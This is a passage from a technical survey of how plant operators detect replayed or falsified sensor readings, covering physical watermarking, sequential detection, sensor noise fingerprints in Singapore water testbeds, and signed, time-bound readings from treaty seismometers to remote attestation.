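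The overseer can limit the loss of control performance by choosing the disturbance carefully. In a plant with several inputs, the best watermark generally disturbs one combination of them, the one that gives the most evidence for a given loss of performance. A designer can also make successive watermark values depend on each other, so that the disturbance varies at a rate the plant responds to well, but this makes the next value easier to predict from earlier ones. Another scheme runs the watermark only at intervals, which reduces the loss but leaves the plant unprotected in between.

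Sequential detection tries to raise an alarm as soon as there is enough evidence. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2022) uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. After each reading, the detector adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between a replay and honest data to a running total, which it resets to zero whenever it becomes negative. It raises an alarm when the total passes the logarithm of the chosen average number of readings between false alarms.

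When false alarms are rare, the delay before detection is roughly

ln(readings between false alarms) / D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence per reading. In the simplified example, D is close to g²/2. An hourly cold-store monitor that allows one false alarm in ten years has 87,600 readings between false alarms. With g = 0.3, it would take about 240 readings, or ten days, to detect a replay.

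Naha and colleagues found in simulations that their method detected replays sooner than an established watermark detector did at the same control cost. They also showed that the detector should allow for delays in the plant. If a command takes two steps to reach a sensor, the detector should compare the latest reading with an older watermark value, because using the latest value discards most of the evidence.

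One of their simulated plants was a standard system of four water tanks, but they made its level sensors more sensitive so that the watermark's immediate effect was large enough to matter. The designer of a real plant may not be able to do this and might have to use a stronger watermark.

### A test on a water network

Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, tested watermarks on WADI, a scaled-down city water network in Singapore. Watermarks were needed because earlier experiments there had shown that an attacker could hide a simulated theft of water by replaying data from all the sensors and valves that the detector used, which kept the residuals within their normal limits.

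Six tanks on the network represent consumers. Each has an adjustable inlet valve and a flow meter, and the controller normally opens the valve just far enough to supply 0.15 cubic metres an hour. The researchers overrode the controller and moved the valves to random positions between 25% and 45% open. They chose this range so that consumers would still receive enough water on average. Changing the position made little difference to the flow below 20%, and the flow was already close to its maximum above 45%.

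The detector used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether a block of residuals looked like data from the watermarked system or like a replay of data recorded without a watermark. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions.

| Readings in each block | Replays detected at the first five tanks | Replays detected at the sixth tank |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67–88% | 53% |
| 30 | 68–89% | 50% |
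| 60 | 72–91% | 57% |
| 120 | 89–100% | 60% |
| 250 | 100% | 71% |
| 500 | 100% | 81% |

The sixth tank shows that one design may not suit every part of a plant. Ahmed and colleagues gave all six valves the same range to keep the experiment simple, although ideally they would have modelled each tank separately. Their results table also omits false alarm rates, the share of genuine blocks that the same thresholds would have flagged.

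The percentages come from few blocks. The 70.59% reported for the sixth tank corresponds to 12 of 17 blocks or 24 of 34. Even detecting all 34 of 34 blocks would be consistent with a true miss rate of about 8%.

The watermark was strong enough that the flow visibly followed the valve, so a test that matched each reading to the valve's movements might need far fewer than 250 readings. But the rule of 19/g² would be too optimistic, because readings taken close together are not independent. The experiment did not include an attacker who records data while the watermark is running and replays it later. An overseer would need to check for the exact watermark sequence to detect such an attacker reliably.

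### Dynamic watermarking and silent sensors

Bharadwaj Satchidanandan and P. R. Kumar extended the idea from replays to falsified readings in general. Their method, dynamic watermarking, also adds a private random signal to the commands. In the basic version, the overseer checks that the residuals have the right variance and are uncorrelated with the private signal. If the actuators faithfully carry out the commands, an attacker whose readings pass both tests indefinitely can add only distortion with zero average power. Liu and colleagues list extensions of the method to plants with several inputs and outputs, plants whose state the sensors only partly observe, and noise that is not normally distributed.

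This guarantee applies only to averages over an unlimited time, so a short attack may go undetected. Detecting a long attack with a faint watermark still takes many readings.

PyCRA, which Yasser Shoukry and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a much stronger challenge. It protects active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back, as radar does. At random moments the sensor briefly stops transmitting. The receiver should then pick up only background noise, so a continuing signal must come from somewhere else, such as an attacker's transmitter. The researchers demonstrated this on the type of magnetic sensor that measures wheel speed and on radio-frequency identification tags.

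Since the returning signal is normally much stronger than the noise, a few silences are enough to detect a replay. If the sensor is silent 5% of the time, a replayed recording has about a 5% chance of also being silent at any given challenge, and about a 1 in 8,000 chance of passing three separate challenges.

An attacker can try to detect each silence and stop transmitting. The defence relies on the receiver making its next measurement before the attacker's equipment can react, so faster equipment could defeat it. PyCRA also can't be used with an ordinary thermometer, which has no transmission to interrupt; the overseer would have to disturb the temperature instead.

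### Attackers who know the process

A watermark fails if the attacker can calculate the correct response to it. Rubio-Hernan and colleagues (2017) distinguish attackers who only interfere with data from "cyber-physical" adversaries, who also learn how the plant behaves. They found that Mo and Sinopoli's scheme and a later version of it did not detect cyber-physical adversaries.

An attacker who sees both the commands and the readings can use the watermark to learn the plant's response. In the simplified example, suppose the attacker watches N readings, estimates how strongly the plant responds and uses that estimate to fake readings. The slight error in the estimate leaves a mismatch that is typically 1/√N times the size of the noise. By the earlier rule, the overseer would need about 19N readings to detect it, so an attacker who watched for a month could typically remain hidden for about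 a year and a half. A stronger watermark would not help, because it would make the response easier to learn by the same amount.

Ahmed and colleagues reply that even an attacker who learns the watermark's distribution can't know its next value, and that collecting enough readings to react would take long enough to expose the attack. This argument works against an attacker who can see only the readings, but not against one who sees each command as the controller sends it.

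Stuxnet had that kind of access. According to Langner, its code sat between the controller's normal program and the plant's sensors and valves, so any watermarked command would have passed through it. A watermark would still have exposed the original worm, because its fixed 21-second loop of sensor readings would not have responded to the watermark. But its makers knew the plant in detail and could have added code to simulate the response.

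Attackers who can read the sensors live can instead carry out a covert attack. They send a harmful command, calculate its effect and subtract that effect from the genuine readings before passing them on. In a linear plant, the altered readings still contain the real noise and the real response to the watermark, so if the attacker's model is exact, no test on the readings can reveal the attack. A covert attack requires far more knowledge than a replay, so a watermark that forces attackers to use one still makes their work harder.

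Rubio-Hernan's group proposed using several watermarks, which helps against an attacker who has learned the statistics of one of them but doesn't stop one who sees every command and knows the plant's response. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues describe a "moving target" defense, which keeps changing the system's dynamics so that an attacker's old model is no longer accurate.

Riccardo Ferrari and André Teixeira put the watermark on the sensor's output instead. A filter at the sensor alters each reading using secret settings that change over time, and a matching filter at the receiver restores the original value. A replayed reading is distorted because the receiver decodes it with settings that have changed since it was recorded. The watermark doesn't disturb the plant in normal operation because the controller gets the restored values. But Naha and colleagues warn that the method may fail if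 the attacker can reach the signal before the first filter. A watermark in the commands can detect a replay inserted there.

### Slow plants and wear

Many signals are steady because the process responds slowly. Suppose that after a change in cooling power, a cold store takes ten hours to get 63% of the way to its new temperature. If the watermark changes the cooling power every hour, the temperature gets only about 10% of the way before the next change. Holding each random setting for ten hours moves the temperature more, but gives the overseer fewer independent challenges and the attacker more time to recognise each one.

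The Singapore researchers ran into both problems. Small valve movements did not show up on the flow meter, and if the valve moved again too soon, the flow had no time to settle and became unpredictable. The tanks filled within 150 minutes, and the system took the first 30 to become steady, so each experiment had at most two hours.

Some plants allow little or no watermarking. A compressor that can only be on or off can't accept a small random change in power, although an operator might be able to vary when it switches. A water plant doesn't control the cloudiness of its river, so it can't add a watermark there.

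Frequent movements also use energy and wear out equipment. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this is no longer a serious problem, citing industrial valves that use 0.1 watts and last for more than 200 million cycles. Such a valve would reach that number in about six years at one cycle a second, or about 380 years at one cycle a minute. Their own laboratory trials lasted only a few weeks.

The detector needs an accurate model of the plant, which may be hard to obtain and can become outdated. Liu and colleagues describe a method that learns the model from the plant's responses to the watermark, while limiting the increase in control cost. In one simulation, this increase was limited to 10% of the optimal cost. After 10,000 steps of learning, the detector's score rose sharply when an attacker replayed 100 earlier readings. The method assumes that nobody attacks during the learning period. If someone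 did, the detector could learn to treat false readings as normal.

### Watermarks that adapt

Most of the theory assumes a linear plant and a watermark of fixed strength. Recent work relaxes both assumptions. For example, *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) addresses nonlinear systems.

*DynaMark* (Aftabi, Hanchate and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the most reward. The reward combines detection, energy use and control performance. The program keeps the watermark faint during normal operation and strengthens it when the detector's output suggests an attack. The paper also calls this dynamic watermarking, but uses "dynamic" to mean that the watermark's strength changes, whereas the strength can stay constant in Satchidanandan and Kumar's method.

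The researchers tested DynaMark on a digital emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller, a simulated spring system and a physical stepper motor. They report faster detection and less performance loss than with the alternatives they tried. The motor test extends the evidence beyond simulation, but the researchers note that users must tune the method to each process. An adaptive watermark still can't entirely avoid the 19/g² rule, because the first suspicion must come from the faint watermark. If g is 0.1 at that stage, evidence will accumulate slowly.

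Cameras are harder to check than thermometers because one image contains thousands of numbers, and no simple equation predicts how they will change. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) applies watermarks to a simulated robot arm that must reach a target without hitting a person's moving arm. If an attacker replays old video, the robot may move towards a person whom the controller can't see.

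Their system adds small secret movements, called a watermark, to the robot's commands. One neural network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how that list should change after the watermarked commands. A cumulative-sum detector adds up the differences between the predicted and actual lists. If the evidence of a replay persists, the system ignores the camera and brings the robot to a smooth stop using position and velocity sensors, which are assumed to be trustworthy. During training, a penalty for coming too close to the person discourages dangerous watermarks.

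The calculation for the camera matches the one for a single sensor. Parameshwaran and colleagues show that, if the old scene resembles the present one and the watermark is small, a replay increases the spread of the residuals both because the new watermark is missing and because the old one is still present.

But the watermark moves only the robot. An attacker who could paste a live image of the robot over an old image of the person would preserve the response the detector checks for, while hiding the part of the scene that matters most for safety. This is harder than replaying a video, but the attacker would not need to know the watermark. To detect this attack, the overseer would need a disturbance that also affects the image of the person, such as a random change in the lighting.

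## Noise fingerprints of sensors in a water treatment testbed

A sensor fingerprint uses the noise already in a sensor's readings to show where they came from, without disturbing the process as a physical watermark does. Small manufacturing differences give each sensor its own noise pattern, which can distinguish it from others of the same model.

Chuadhry Mujeeb Ahmed and colleagues at the Singapore University of Technology and Design studied these fingerprints on two research plants. SWaT treats water in six stages, from raw water through chemical dosing and filtration to storage. WADI is the scaled-down water network where Ahmed later tested watermarks. Two of them, Ochoa and Chuadhry (2019), explain in *Sensor and Process Fingerprinting in Industrial Control Systems* why they did not rely on cryptography. Many industrial protocols don't support it, the devices have little computing power,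 and attackers can steal keys. Cryptography also doesn't help if someone falsifies the signal before the device protects it.

### Why two identical sensors differ

Ahmed and Zhou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*, trace the noise to particular parts of each sensor. An ultrasonic level sensor sends a pulse of sound at the water and times the echo. A ceramic part turns the echo into a voltage, and its electrical resistance affects how much random noise it adds. A radar level sensor times the echo of microwaves instead. Its noise depends on how closely the antenna and cable match electrically and on the angle of the beam, both of which vary slightly from sensor to sensor. In an electromagnetic flow meter, the noise depends on electrode size and coil alignment.

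Some of these differences come from the installation. Tank walls reflect sound, for example, so an ultrasonic sensor may be noisier in one tank than in another. A fingerprint that identifies a device must stay the same when the device is moved to a different tank.

### From readings to a fingerprint

Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017), in *NoiSense*, tested 44 sensors. Twenty-one were industrial sensors in the two plants, which measured level, flow and pressure. The other 23 were cheap ultrasonic sensors. The method has five steps:

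1. The researchers record one reading a second while the measured quantity stays constant. For a level sensor, this means that no water enters or leaves the tank. For a flow meter, a pump runs steadily.
2. They divide the readings into blocks, usually of 120.
3. They calculate eight features of each block. Five describe the readings themselves: the average, the standard deviation, the average absolute deviation, the asymmetry and the weight of extreme values. Three describe the frequencies that make up the signal.
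4. They use a third of the blocks to train a support vector machine, a program that learns boundaries between groups of labelled examples.
5. The trained program decides which sensor produced each new block. If it names a different sensor from the expected one, the overseer has a reason to investigate.

The spread of the noise alone can't distinguish many sensors. With 120 independent, normally distributed readings, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 6.5%, so two sensors would need to differ in spread by about 25% for a test to confuse them only 2.5% of the time. When Ahmed and colleagues mounted ten sensors of one model on the same tank, some had a distinctive spread, but three still overlapped even when the researchers also compared their averages. The average absolute deviation separated those three. In normal noise, this measure is always about 0.8 of the standard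 deviation and adds no information, so the noise of these sensors was probably not quite normal.

The average reading is a less dependable clue. One sensor may consistently read slightly higher than another at the same water level, but whoever monitors a plant seldom knows the exact level, and so can't tell a sensor's usual offset from slightly deeper water. The zero-frequency component, one of the frequency features, has the same weakness because it is the absolute value of the average multiplied by the number of readings.

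A steady quantity makes the fingerprint easier to measure. If the water level is constant, nearly all the variation comes from the sensor, whereas moving water adds sloshing and other disturbances. But the record must keep enough digits to show the noise. Ochoa and Chuadhry show seven readings from a sensor facing a wall about 30 centimetres away, ranging from 30.34 to 30.56. Rounding to the nearest half centimetre turns all seven into 30.5 and erases the fingerprint. The flow meters report exactly zero when the water stops, which also hides their noise, so the researchers could fingerprint them only while water was flowing.

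### Accuracy and false alarms

Each result in the table comes from telling apart sensors of the same model.

| Sensors | Number | Reported accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic level sensors, SWaT | 3 | 90% | 33% |
| Flow meters, SWaT | 4 | 96% | 25% |
| Flow meters, WADI | 4 | 98.2% | 25% |
| Radar level sensors, WADI | 2 | 99% | 50% |
| Pressure sensors | 8 | 92.5% | 13% |
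| Cheap ultrasonic sensors, 5 volts | 15 | 97.7% | 7% |
| Cheap ultrasonic sensors, lower voltage | 5 | 97.4% | 20% |
| Cheap single-transducer sonar sensors | 3 | 90% | 33% |

The accuracy formula in *NoiSense* also gives credit for every sensor that the program correctly rules out, so random guessing among 20 sensors would score about 90%. The published figures don't seem to come from this formula. In a test of 20 cheap sensors, the program correctly identified an average of about 97.5% of each sensor's blocks, which is close to the reported accuracy of 96.4%.

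The 90% result for the three ultrasonic level sensors in SWaT is the best evidence that the method identifies the devices themselves. The researchers trained the program with each sensor on its usual tank, then tested it with the sensors on the other tanks, over six months. They could not swap the flow meters, which are built into the pipes, so the program may have learned to recognise a particular pipe and pump as well as the meter.

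For an overseer, the false alarm rate is how often the program rejects a sensor's own blocks. Ahmed and colleagues use "false positive" for the opposite error, in which the program accepts another sensor's block as genuine. Among the 20 cheap sensors, that error occurred at most 0.74% of the time. The program rejected genuine blocks more often, about 2.5% of the time on average and 14% for one sensor.

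At two minutes per block, a sensor produces 720 blocks a day. A false alarm rate of 2.5% would mean 18 false alarms a day per sensor, and the worst sensor would cause about 100. The overseer could raise an alarm only after three rejected blocks in a row. If the errors were independent, a typical sensor would then cause a false alarm about once in three months, but the worst would still cause two a day.

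The 0.74% miss rate is an average over blocks from 19 other sensors, so it could also hide frequent errors on one similar sensor. If all the errors came from that sensor, the program would accept its blocks about 14% of the time. A replacement sensor from outside the group is a further problem, because a program trained to choose among 20 sensors has to give it one of the 20 names.

Accuracy was 97.0% with five cheap sensors, 97.9% with ten and 96.4% with 20, so adding sensors did not clearly reduce it. Ochoa and Chuadhry later reported 99% in tests with up to 60 cheap sensors, in which the program only had to check whether a block came from its stated sensor. Because the program compares only eight features, some sensors in a large enough group will have overlapping fingerprints, although Ahmed and colleagues argue that each new device has a unique one.

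### Fingerprints from moving water

Waiting for a tank to become still leaves the sensor unchecked while the tank fills and empties. Ahmed, Ochoa and colleagues, in *NoisePrint*, avoid this by using a model to remove the expected movement. In a tank, the water level rises at a rate of

(inflow − outflow) / area of the tank.

As in the watermark detectors, a Kalman filter predicts each reading. It uses this rule and the commands to the pumps and valves. The residual contains both the sensor's noise and disturbances such as sloshing. The researchers then calculated the same eight features from blocks of residuals. For WADI, which was too complicated to model from physical laws, they fitted a model to 14 days of data.

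The program identified nine WADI sensors with accuracies of 90.0% to 96.4%. These figures are less impressive than they look because the program only had to determine whether each block came from one particular sensor. If the test contained equal amounts of data from all nine sensors, rejecting every block would give 89% accuracy.

*NoisePrint* also tested attacks on SWaT. In one, the attackers added 1 centimetre to the reported water level. In the others, they used full knowledge of the usual detectors to keep every residual just below the alarm threshold. Two standard detectors caught the added centimetre but missed the other attacks, while the fingerprint method detected all of them with 100% accuracy.

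The result is weaker evidence for fingerprinting than it might seem. The attackers made the residual almost perfectly constant to stay just below the threshold, so a variance check would have detected the missing noise without any information about the individual sensor.

The fingerprint method needs 120 readings, or two minutes of data, before its first decision. With the published filter settings, an attacker who held the first tank's residual at the threshold could move the reported level away from the true level by about 1 centimetre a minute, or about 2 centimetres before that decision. The tank normally stops filling 20 centimetres below its overflow level, so the delay seems tolerable for this tank.

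Ahmed, Zhou and Mathur (2018), in *Noise matters*, applied the residual method to more of SWaT's sensors and identified some with up to 98% accuracy. They also designed stealthy attacks against their method, and report detecting a variety of attacks with high accuracy. Ochoa and Chuadhry report 96% for tests on up to 18 sensors. According to Thompson's slides on *Noise Matters*, halving the block to 60 readings reduced accuracy from 98% to 95%. Thompson also notes that a one-class program did better than one that chose among several sensors. A one-class program learns what one sensor's genuine data look like and rejects anything too different, so it doesn't have to label an unknown replacement as a familiar sensor.

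The process can have a fingerprint too. *Process Skew* (Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues, 2020) adds up the differences between a tank's designed and measured levels as it fills or empties. The slope of this total shows how much faster or slower the process runs than designed. This fingerprint disappears when the water is still, which is when the sensor's noise is easiest to isolate.

### Which fabrications the fingerprint detects

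A constant value is the easiest fabrication to catch because it has no noise. Checking for noise can also reveal crude sabotage such as cutting a sensor's wire, which in some control systems raises no alarm by default and leaves the display showing a constant.

Data from a random-number generator also lack the fingerprint, unless the faker has matched the sensor's noise. The fingerprint check is harder to pass than a variance check, because the generated noise must have the right frequencies and shape as well as spread.

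Nudged readings are harder to detect because adding the same amount to every genuine reading leaves the spread, shape and frequencies of the noise unchanged. Only the average changes, and the overseer may not know what it should be. A model helps detect the change when it happens, but the Kalman filter soon adjusts to the new level. With the *NoisePrint* settings, the effect of a sudden 1-centimetre shift on the residual falls below the alarm threshold after about six readings. Blocks recorded later would look normal, and an attacker who introduced the shift gradually could avoid the initial jump.

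A genuine sensor can also measure the wrong thing. An operator could move a cold store's thermometer into a working refrigerator, and its noise would still identify it as the right thermometer. *NoiSense* seeks a fingerprint that stays the same when a sensor is moved between tanks, so its method can't detect such a move. The combined fingerprint in *NoisePrint* might detect it, because sloshing and other disturbances differ between tanks, but replacing a sensor then means collecting new data and updating the plant's model.

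A replay passes the fingerprint check because the copied readings contain the real sensor's noise. The fingerprint identifies which device produced the readings, but not when. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in *NoiSense*, while *NoisePrint* and *Process Skew* exclude replays from the attacks they consider.

### Adding a challenge to detect replays

*NoiSense* proposes a physical challenge to check that readings are fresh. A second ultrasonic device, perhaps floating on the water, detects the level sensor's pulse and, at random times, sends back a false echo close to the real one. The reported level hardly changes, so the pumps keep working normally, but the extra sound alters the sensor's noise. The overseer trains the program to recognise this altered noise and checks that it appears during each challenge, because an old recording would not contain it at the right time.

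The evidence for this idea comes from experiments in which a second ultrasonic transmitter fooled a sensor that was measuring its distance from a wall. The program distinguished normal readings from spoofed ones with at least 99.3% accuracy. The experiments show that a false echo changes the noise, but an attacker who knows about the challenges could try to respond to them.

The researchers argue that such an attacker would need about a minute of data to notice the altered noise, and so would start imitating it too late. The overseer can use that delay by testing the first 60 readings of each challenge separately. In the test of 20 cheap sensors, using blocks of 60 readings was almost as accurate as using blocks of 120. But an attacker with a microphone near the tank might hear the challenge immediately.

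Ahmed and Zhou criticise watermarks and challenges for interfering with a plant's normal operation, and present fingerprints as a passive alternative. But an overseer who has to detect replays needs a challenge, which brings back some interference and so loses one of the method's main advantages.

### Imitating the noise

An attacker who installs a different sensor would find it hard to match the original's noise, because that would mean reproducing its tiny manufacturing faults. Forging the noise is much easier for someone who can alter the digital readings, because they can record the genuine sensor, measure its noise and generate more with the same features.

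Ahmed and colleagues reply that learning the noise of every device takes time and would probably arouse suspicion. But for one sensor, an hour of readings at one a second is enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 1.2%, if the readings are independent. A two-minute block can measure it only to within 6.5%, so the program could not reliably notice an error of 1.2%. By the rule of 6.9/D, detecting that error would take about 14 hours of readings, even for an overseer who knew the genuine standard deviation perfectly. Merely listening also leaves nothing unusual in the readings for the overseer to detect.

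*NoisePrint* acknowledges that its method fails against an attacker who imitates the noise and strictly follows the model of the plant. Ahmed and colleagues argue that this attacker could not do much harm, because the false readings would have to match the model's predictions. That argument is reasonable when the attacker wants to report an empty tank as full, but much weaker for a steady signal, where the model predicts no change and the attacker usually wants to report none. If a tank developed a leak that the model did not include, the attacker could hide it by reporting a constant level with the right noise.

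### Temperature, ageing and compression

Temperature affects the average of an ultrasonic sensor's readings much more than their spread. Sound travels about 0.6 metres per second faster for each extra degree Celsius. If the sensor doesn't correct for this, warming the air from 20°C to 35°C makes a surface 1 metre away seem about 26 millimetres closer. The power of the thermal noise in the sensor's ceramic part is proportional to the part's absolute temperature, so the same warming would increase the noise's standard deviation by only about 2.5% if the resistance stayed the same.

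*NoiSense* suggests that temperature affects all the sensors in a similar way, so the overseer could cancel out its effect. This works for sensors in the same room, but may not if one tank is in the sun and another is in the shade. Ochoa and Chuadhry report testing fingerprints between 20 and 35 degrees, so using them in a cold store would require new tests.

Sensor fingerprints seem to change slowly enough to manage. The ultrasonic sensors in SWaT kept theirs for six months, and Ochoa and Chuadhry say the cheap sensors' fingerprints were still valid after four years. The researchers still recommend retraining the program after each maintenance round, because sensors wear out and real plants are harsher than laboratories. As with the watermark detector that learns its own model, retraining is safe only if nobody is already supplying false readings.

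Compression can remove the evidence altogether. Some data loggers store a new value only when it differs from the last by more than a set amount, which can turn a steady, noisy signal into a flat line. Others store one average a minute. Averaging 60 independent readings reduces the standard deviation by a factor of nearly eight and removes the faster variations. Collecting 120 values would also take two hours, and a program trained on one-second readings would not recognise them. The overseer therefore needs to calculate the features before the logger compresses the data, or train the program on compressed readings, which will probably make it less accurate.

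### Valves, pumps and cameras

Valves and pumps have fingerprints in the time they take to respond. In *Time Constant*, Ahmed, Prakash and colleagues (2024) measured how long the flow took to change after a command to open or close a valve, or to switch a pump. Five valves of the same model had different response times in the laboratory, with a few overlaps, and the best programs distinguished two valves and two pumps in SWaT without error. In ten hours of live tests, a detector based on these times caught all 105 attacks that rapidly switched equipment on and off. It caught only five of 29 attacks that reported a constant flow, because it can measure a response time only when a valve or pump operates. To detect replays, the researchers added a secret random delay to each command. Replays were easy to detect with a delay of 35 seconds, but not with one of 5 seconds. The researchers expect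 response times to change as equipment ages, although ageing should not affect the added delay, which the controller sets.

*NoiSense* is modeled on camera identification. In a method that Lukáš, Fridrich and Goljan published in 2006, an investigator filters many photographs from one camera to isolate their noise, then averages the results. As Ahmed and colleagues explain, the average is a reference pattern, and the investigator attributes a new photograph to the camera whose pattern it matches best. This evidence can be much stronger than for a level sensor, because a camera's pattern repeats from one photograph to the next, while only the statistics of a level sensor's noise repeat. If the pattern is 1% as strong as the other noise in each pixel, comparing a million independent pixels still gives a match about ten standard deviations above chance. Strong compression weakens the pattern,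 and many current phones merge several exposures, which can blur or shift it. Someone with enough photographs from a camera can also estimate its pattern and add it to a fake, and an old photograph presented as new already has the right pattern.

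## Signed and time-bound readings from treaty seismometers to remote attestation

Anyone who can alter a sensor's digital readings can also imitate its noise. Forging a digital signature is much harder, because making one requires a secret number that never has to leave the sensor. Some of the earliest work on signed measurements came from nuclear arms control, where the country best placed to falsify a reading also had a right to see it.

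### A seismometer on the other side's territory

Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, spent nearly two decades studying how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. An underground explosion shakes the ground, so each country would put seismometers at the other's test sites. Gustavus Simmons, who led Sandia's work on cryptography, called the country being watched the host and the country watching it the monitor. The ground is quiet most of the time, so a host that wanted to hide a test could send the monitor readings of quiet ground instead.

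The monitor therefore needed proof that the data were genuine. The host worried that a rival's instrument might be sending home military secrets along with the seismic data. It wanted to read everything that left the site, so the monitor could not encrypt the data and keep the key secret.

Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the design's physical safeguards. Engineers would put the sensors in a steel tube, lower it into a borehole and fill the hole with concrete. Anyone digging towards the seismometer would shake it, so it would probably detect tampering by itself. Inspectors would also make random visits.

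### From a secret suffix to a signature

A receiver can recognise a genuine message only if it contains something the receiver already expects. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives the example of a 48-bit message followed by 16 zeros. The sender encrypts all 64 bits together so nobody can cut off the zeros and attach them to another message. If a forger sends a random 64-bit block, it has a 1 in 65,536 chance of decrypting to something that ends in 16 zeros.

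If the same key encrypts and decrypts, a host that has the key in advance can read each message but can also forge one. The monitor could instead hand over the key after each transmission and then use a new one, but until the host received the key, it would have to trust that the message contained only the readings.

Public-key cryptography removes this conflict by using two keys, one to encrypt and another to decrypt. The sensor keeps the encryption key secret, and anyone can have the decryption key. The host can then read a message before passing it on, but can't create a new one that the monitor would accept.

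Modern digital signatures leave the message readable and protect a short summary of it. In the procedure Omura describes in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications*, the sensor first computes a hash, a fixed-length number that depends on every bit of the message. With a good hash function, it is practically impossible to find two messages with the same hash. The sensor then transforms the hash with its private key to produce the signature. To check the signature, the receiver reverses the transformation with the public key and compares the result with a newly computed hash of the message.

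In RSA, the scheme that Sandia's designers chose, both transformations are powers with a remainder:

signature = H^d mod n

H = signature^e mod n

Here H is the hash, n is the product of two secret prime numbers, d is the private key, and e and n together form the public key. In a toy version with n = 33, d = 7 and e = 3, a hash of 4 gives the signature 16, because 4⁷ leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. The receiver divides 16³ by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out d, but a real n has hundreds of digits.

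### Defectors, hidden parts and hidden messages

Two governments that expected each other to cheat needed more than signed data. If a seismometer recorded a nuclear test, the country that conducted it could say that an official with the key had defected and forged the data. To address this, Sandia's designers had the instrument generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever knew the private key.

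The country that built the instrument could also hide extra parts in it. One proposal was for the builder to supply several copies and let the other side take some apart. If the builder rigs one of ten copies and the other side dismantles nine at random, the rigged copy has only a one-in-ten chance of ending up in the ground.

Simmons found a subtler way to cheat. Some signature schemes use a new random number for each signature, so one message has many valid signatures, and the signer can hide information in the choice among them. To hide ten bits, the signer can try random numbers until the signature contains those bits, which takes about 1,000 attempts on average. The host would see a correct signature on ordinary seismic data.

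Another American proposal would have moved 100 missiles at random among 1,000 silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would have sent one signed bit showing whether a missile was there. The message was not supposed to reveal which silo it came from, but ten bits hidden in the signature would have been enough to identify the silo. The two countries never carried out the proposal. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends a signature scheme with no random choice, such as RSA, wherever a hidden channel would be unacceptable.

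By 1988 Simmons considered the treaty problem solved. Simmons's paper that year, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, joins two or more authentication channels so that each country has to trust only the part it supplied. Nobody could make an undetectable forgery unless all the parties took part. This also protected the host from being accused of an explosion the monitor had invented.

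### A copied signature is still valid

Signatures alone do not prevent replay. If a host country saves an hour of signed data from quiet ground and sends it again during a nuclear test, every signature is still correct. Replaying data from a cold store is even easier, because one signed reading of 4.0 degrees would look right on almost any day. Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* accordingly treats a message's integrity as including that nobody has repeated or delayed it.

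A counter inside the signed message lets the overseer detect a repeated message. If the thermometer numbers its readings, the overseer will notice a second message with the number 500. But the number doesn't show when the thermometer took the reading. An operator who can make the thermometer take two readings an hour instead of one can save half of them, with their signatures, to send on a day when the cooling fails.

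*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* deals with this problem for devices in general. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334 in 2023. In remote attestation, a device signs evidence about itself, such as which software it is running, and a verifier checks the evidence against expected values. The verifier can then sign its verdict for others, so a customer of the cold store would not need to understand every make of thermometer. RFC 9334 compares three ways of establishing freshness.

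**Synchronised clocks.** The device signs the time along with its data, and the verifier accepts the message only if the time is recent enough. The permitted age must allow for the largest expected difference between the two clocks. This works over a one-way link, but the device needs a clock that nobody can tamper with. Many processors have a protected area for secrets but keep the clock outside it. An operator who can set the clock a day ahead can have the thermometer sign readings dated tomorrow while the store is still cold, then submit them tomorrow.

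The verifier sends an unpredictable number, called a nonce, and the device signs it together with the data. A correct reply must have been signed after the verifier chose the nonce, so the device doesn't need a clock. The verifier has to send a message before each reply and remember which nonces are outstanding. The method fails if an attacker can guess the nonces and collect signed replies in advance. It also doesn't show when the measurement was made, because the device could have saved the value long before the nonce arrived.

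A distributor regularly broadcasts a new **epoch identifier** to everyone, and devices include the latest one in whatever they sign. Only the distributor needs a clock, and a verifier with 1,000 thermometers has to remember a few recent identifiers instead of 1,000 nonces. The verifier has to accept more than one identifier because broadcasts arrive late. With a new identifier every minute and delays of up to three minutes, it might accept the last four, so a copied reading could remain usable for several minutes.

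An attacker who can forge epoch identifiers can keep every device in the same epoch forever. Signing the broadcast identifiers prevents this, and numbering them reveals any that go missing. Neither measure stops an attacker from delaying the broadcasts, and a verifier that receives them late can accept old evidence as new.

### One signed reading from a cold store

A nonce and a counter work well together for a thermometer that can receive messages. Suppose the thermometer holds a private key, the overseer has the matching public key, and the last reading was number 8,759.

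1. At 14:00:00 the overseer sends the thermometer a random 128-bit nonce and notes the time.
2. The thermometer measures the temperature and gets 4.02 degrees.
3. It raises its counter to 8,760 in memory that nobody can turn back.
4. It puts its identity, the nonce, the counter and the reading into one message, hashes the message and signs the hash.
5. The reply arrives at 14:00:03. The overseer checks the signature, compares the nonce with the one it sent, confirms that the counter has gone up by exactly one, and rejects the reply if it took more than, say, ten seconds.

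The signature will be wrong if the operator changes 9.10 to 4.02 in transit, and the nonce will be wrong if the operator sends yesterday's reply. A missing reading leaves a gap in the counter, but the gap doesn't show whether the operator deleted the reading or the thermometer restarted at a bad moment.

The nonce has to be long. If it were only 16 bits, an operator who had saved a year of hourly replies would have about a one in eight chance of already holding a reply to the next challenge. With 128 bits, the chance is negligible. Even with the short nonce, the counter would still expose a replayed reply.

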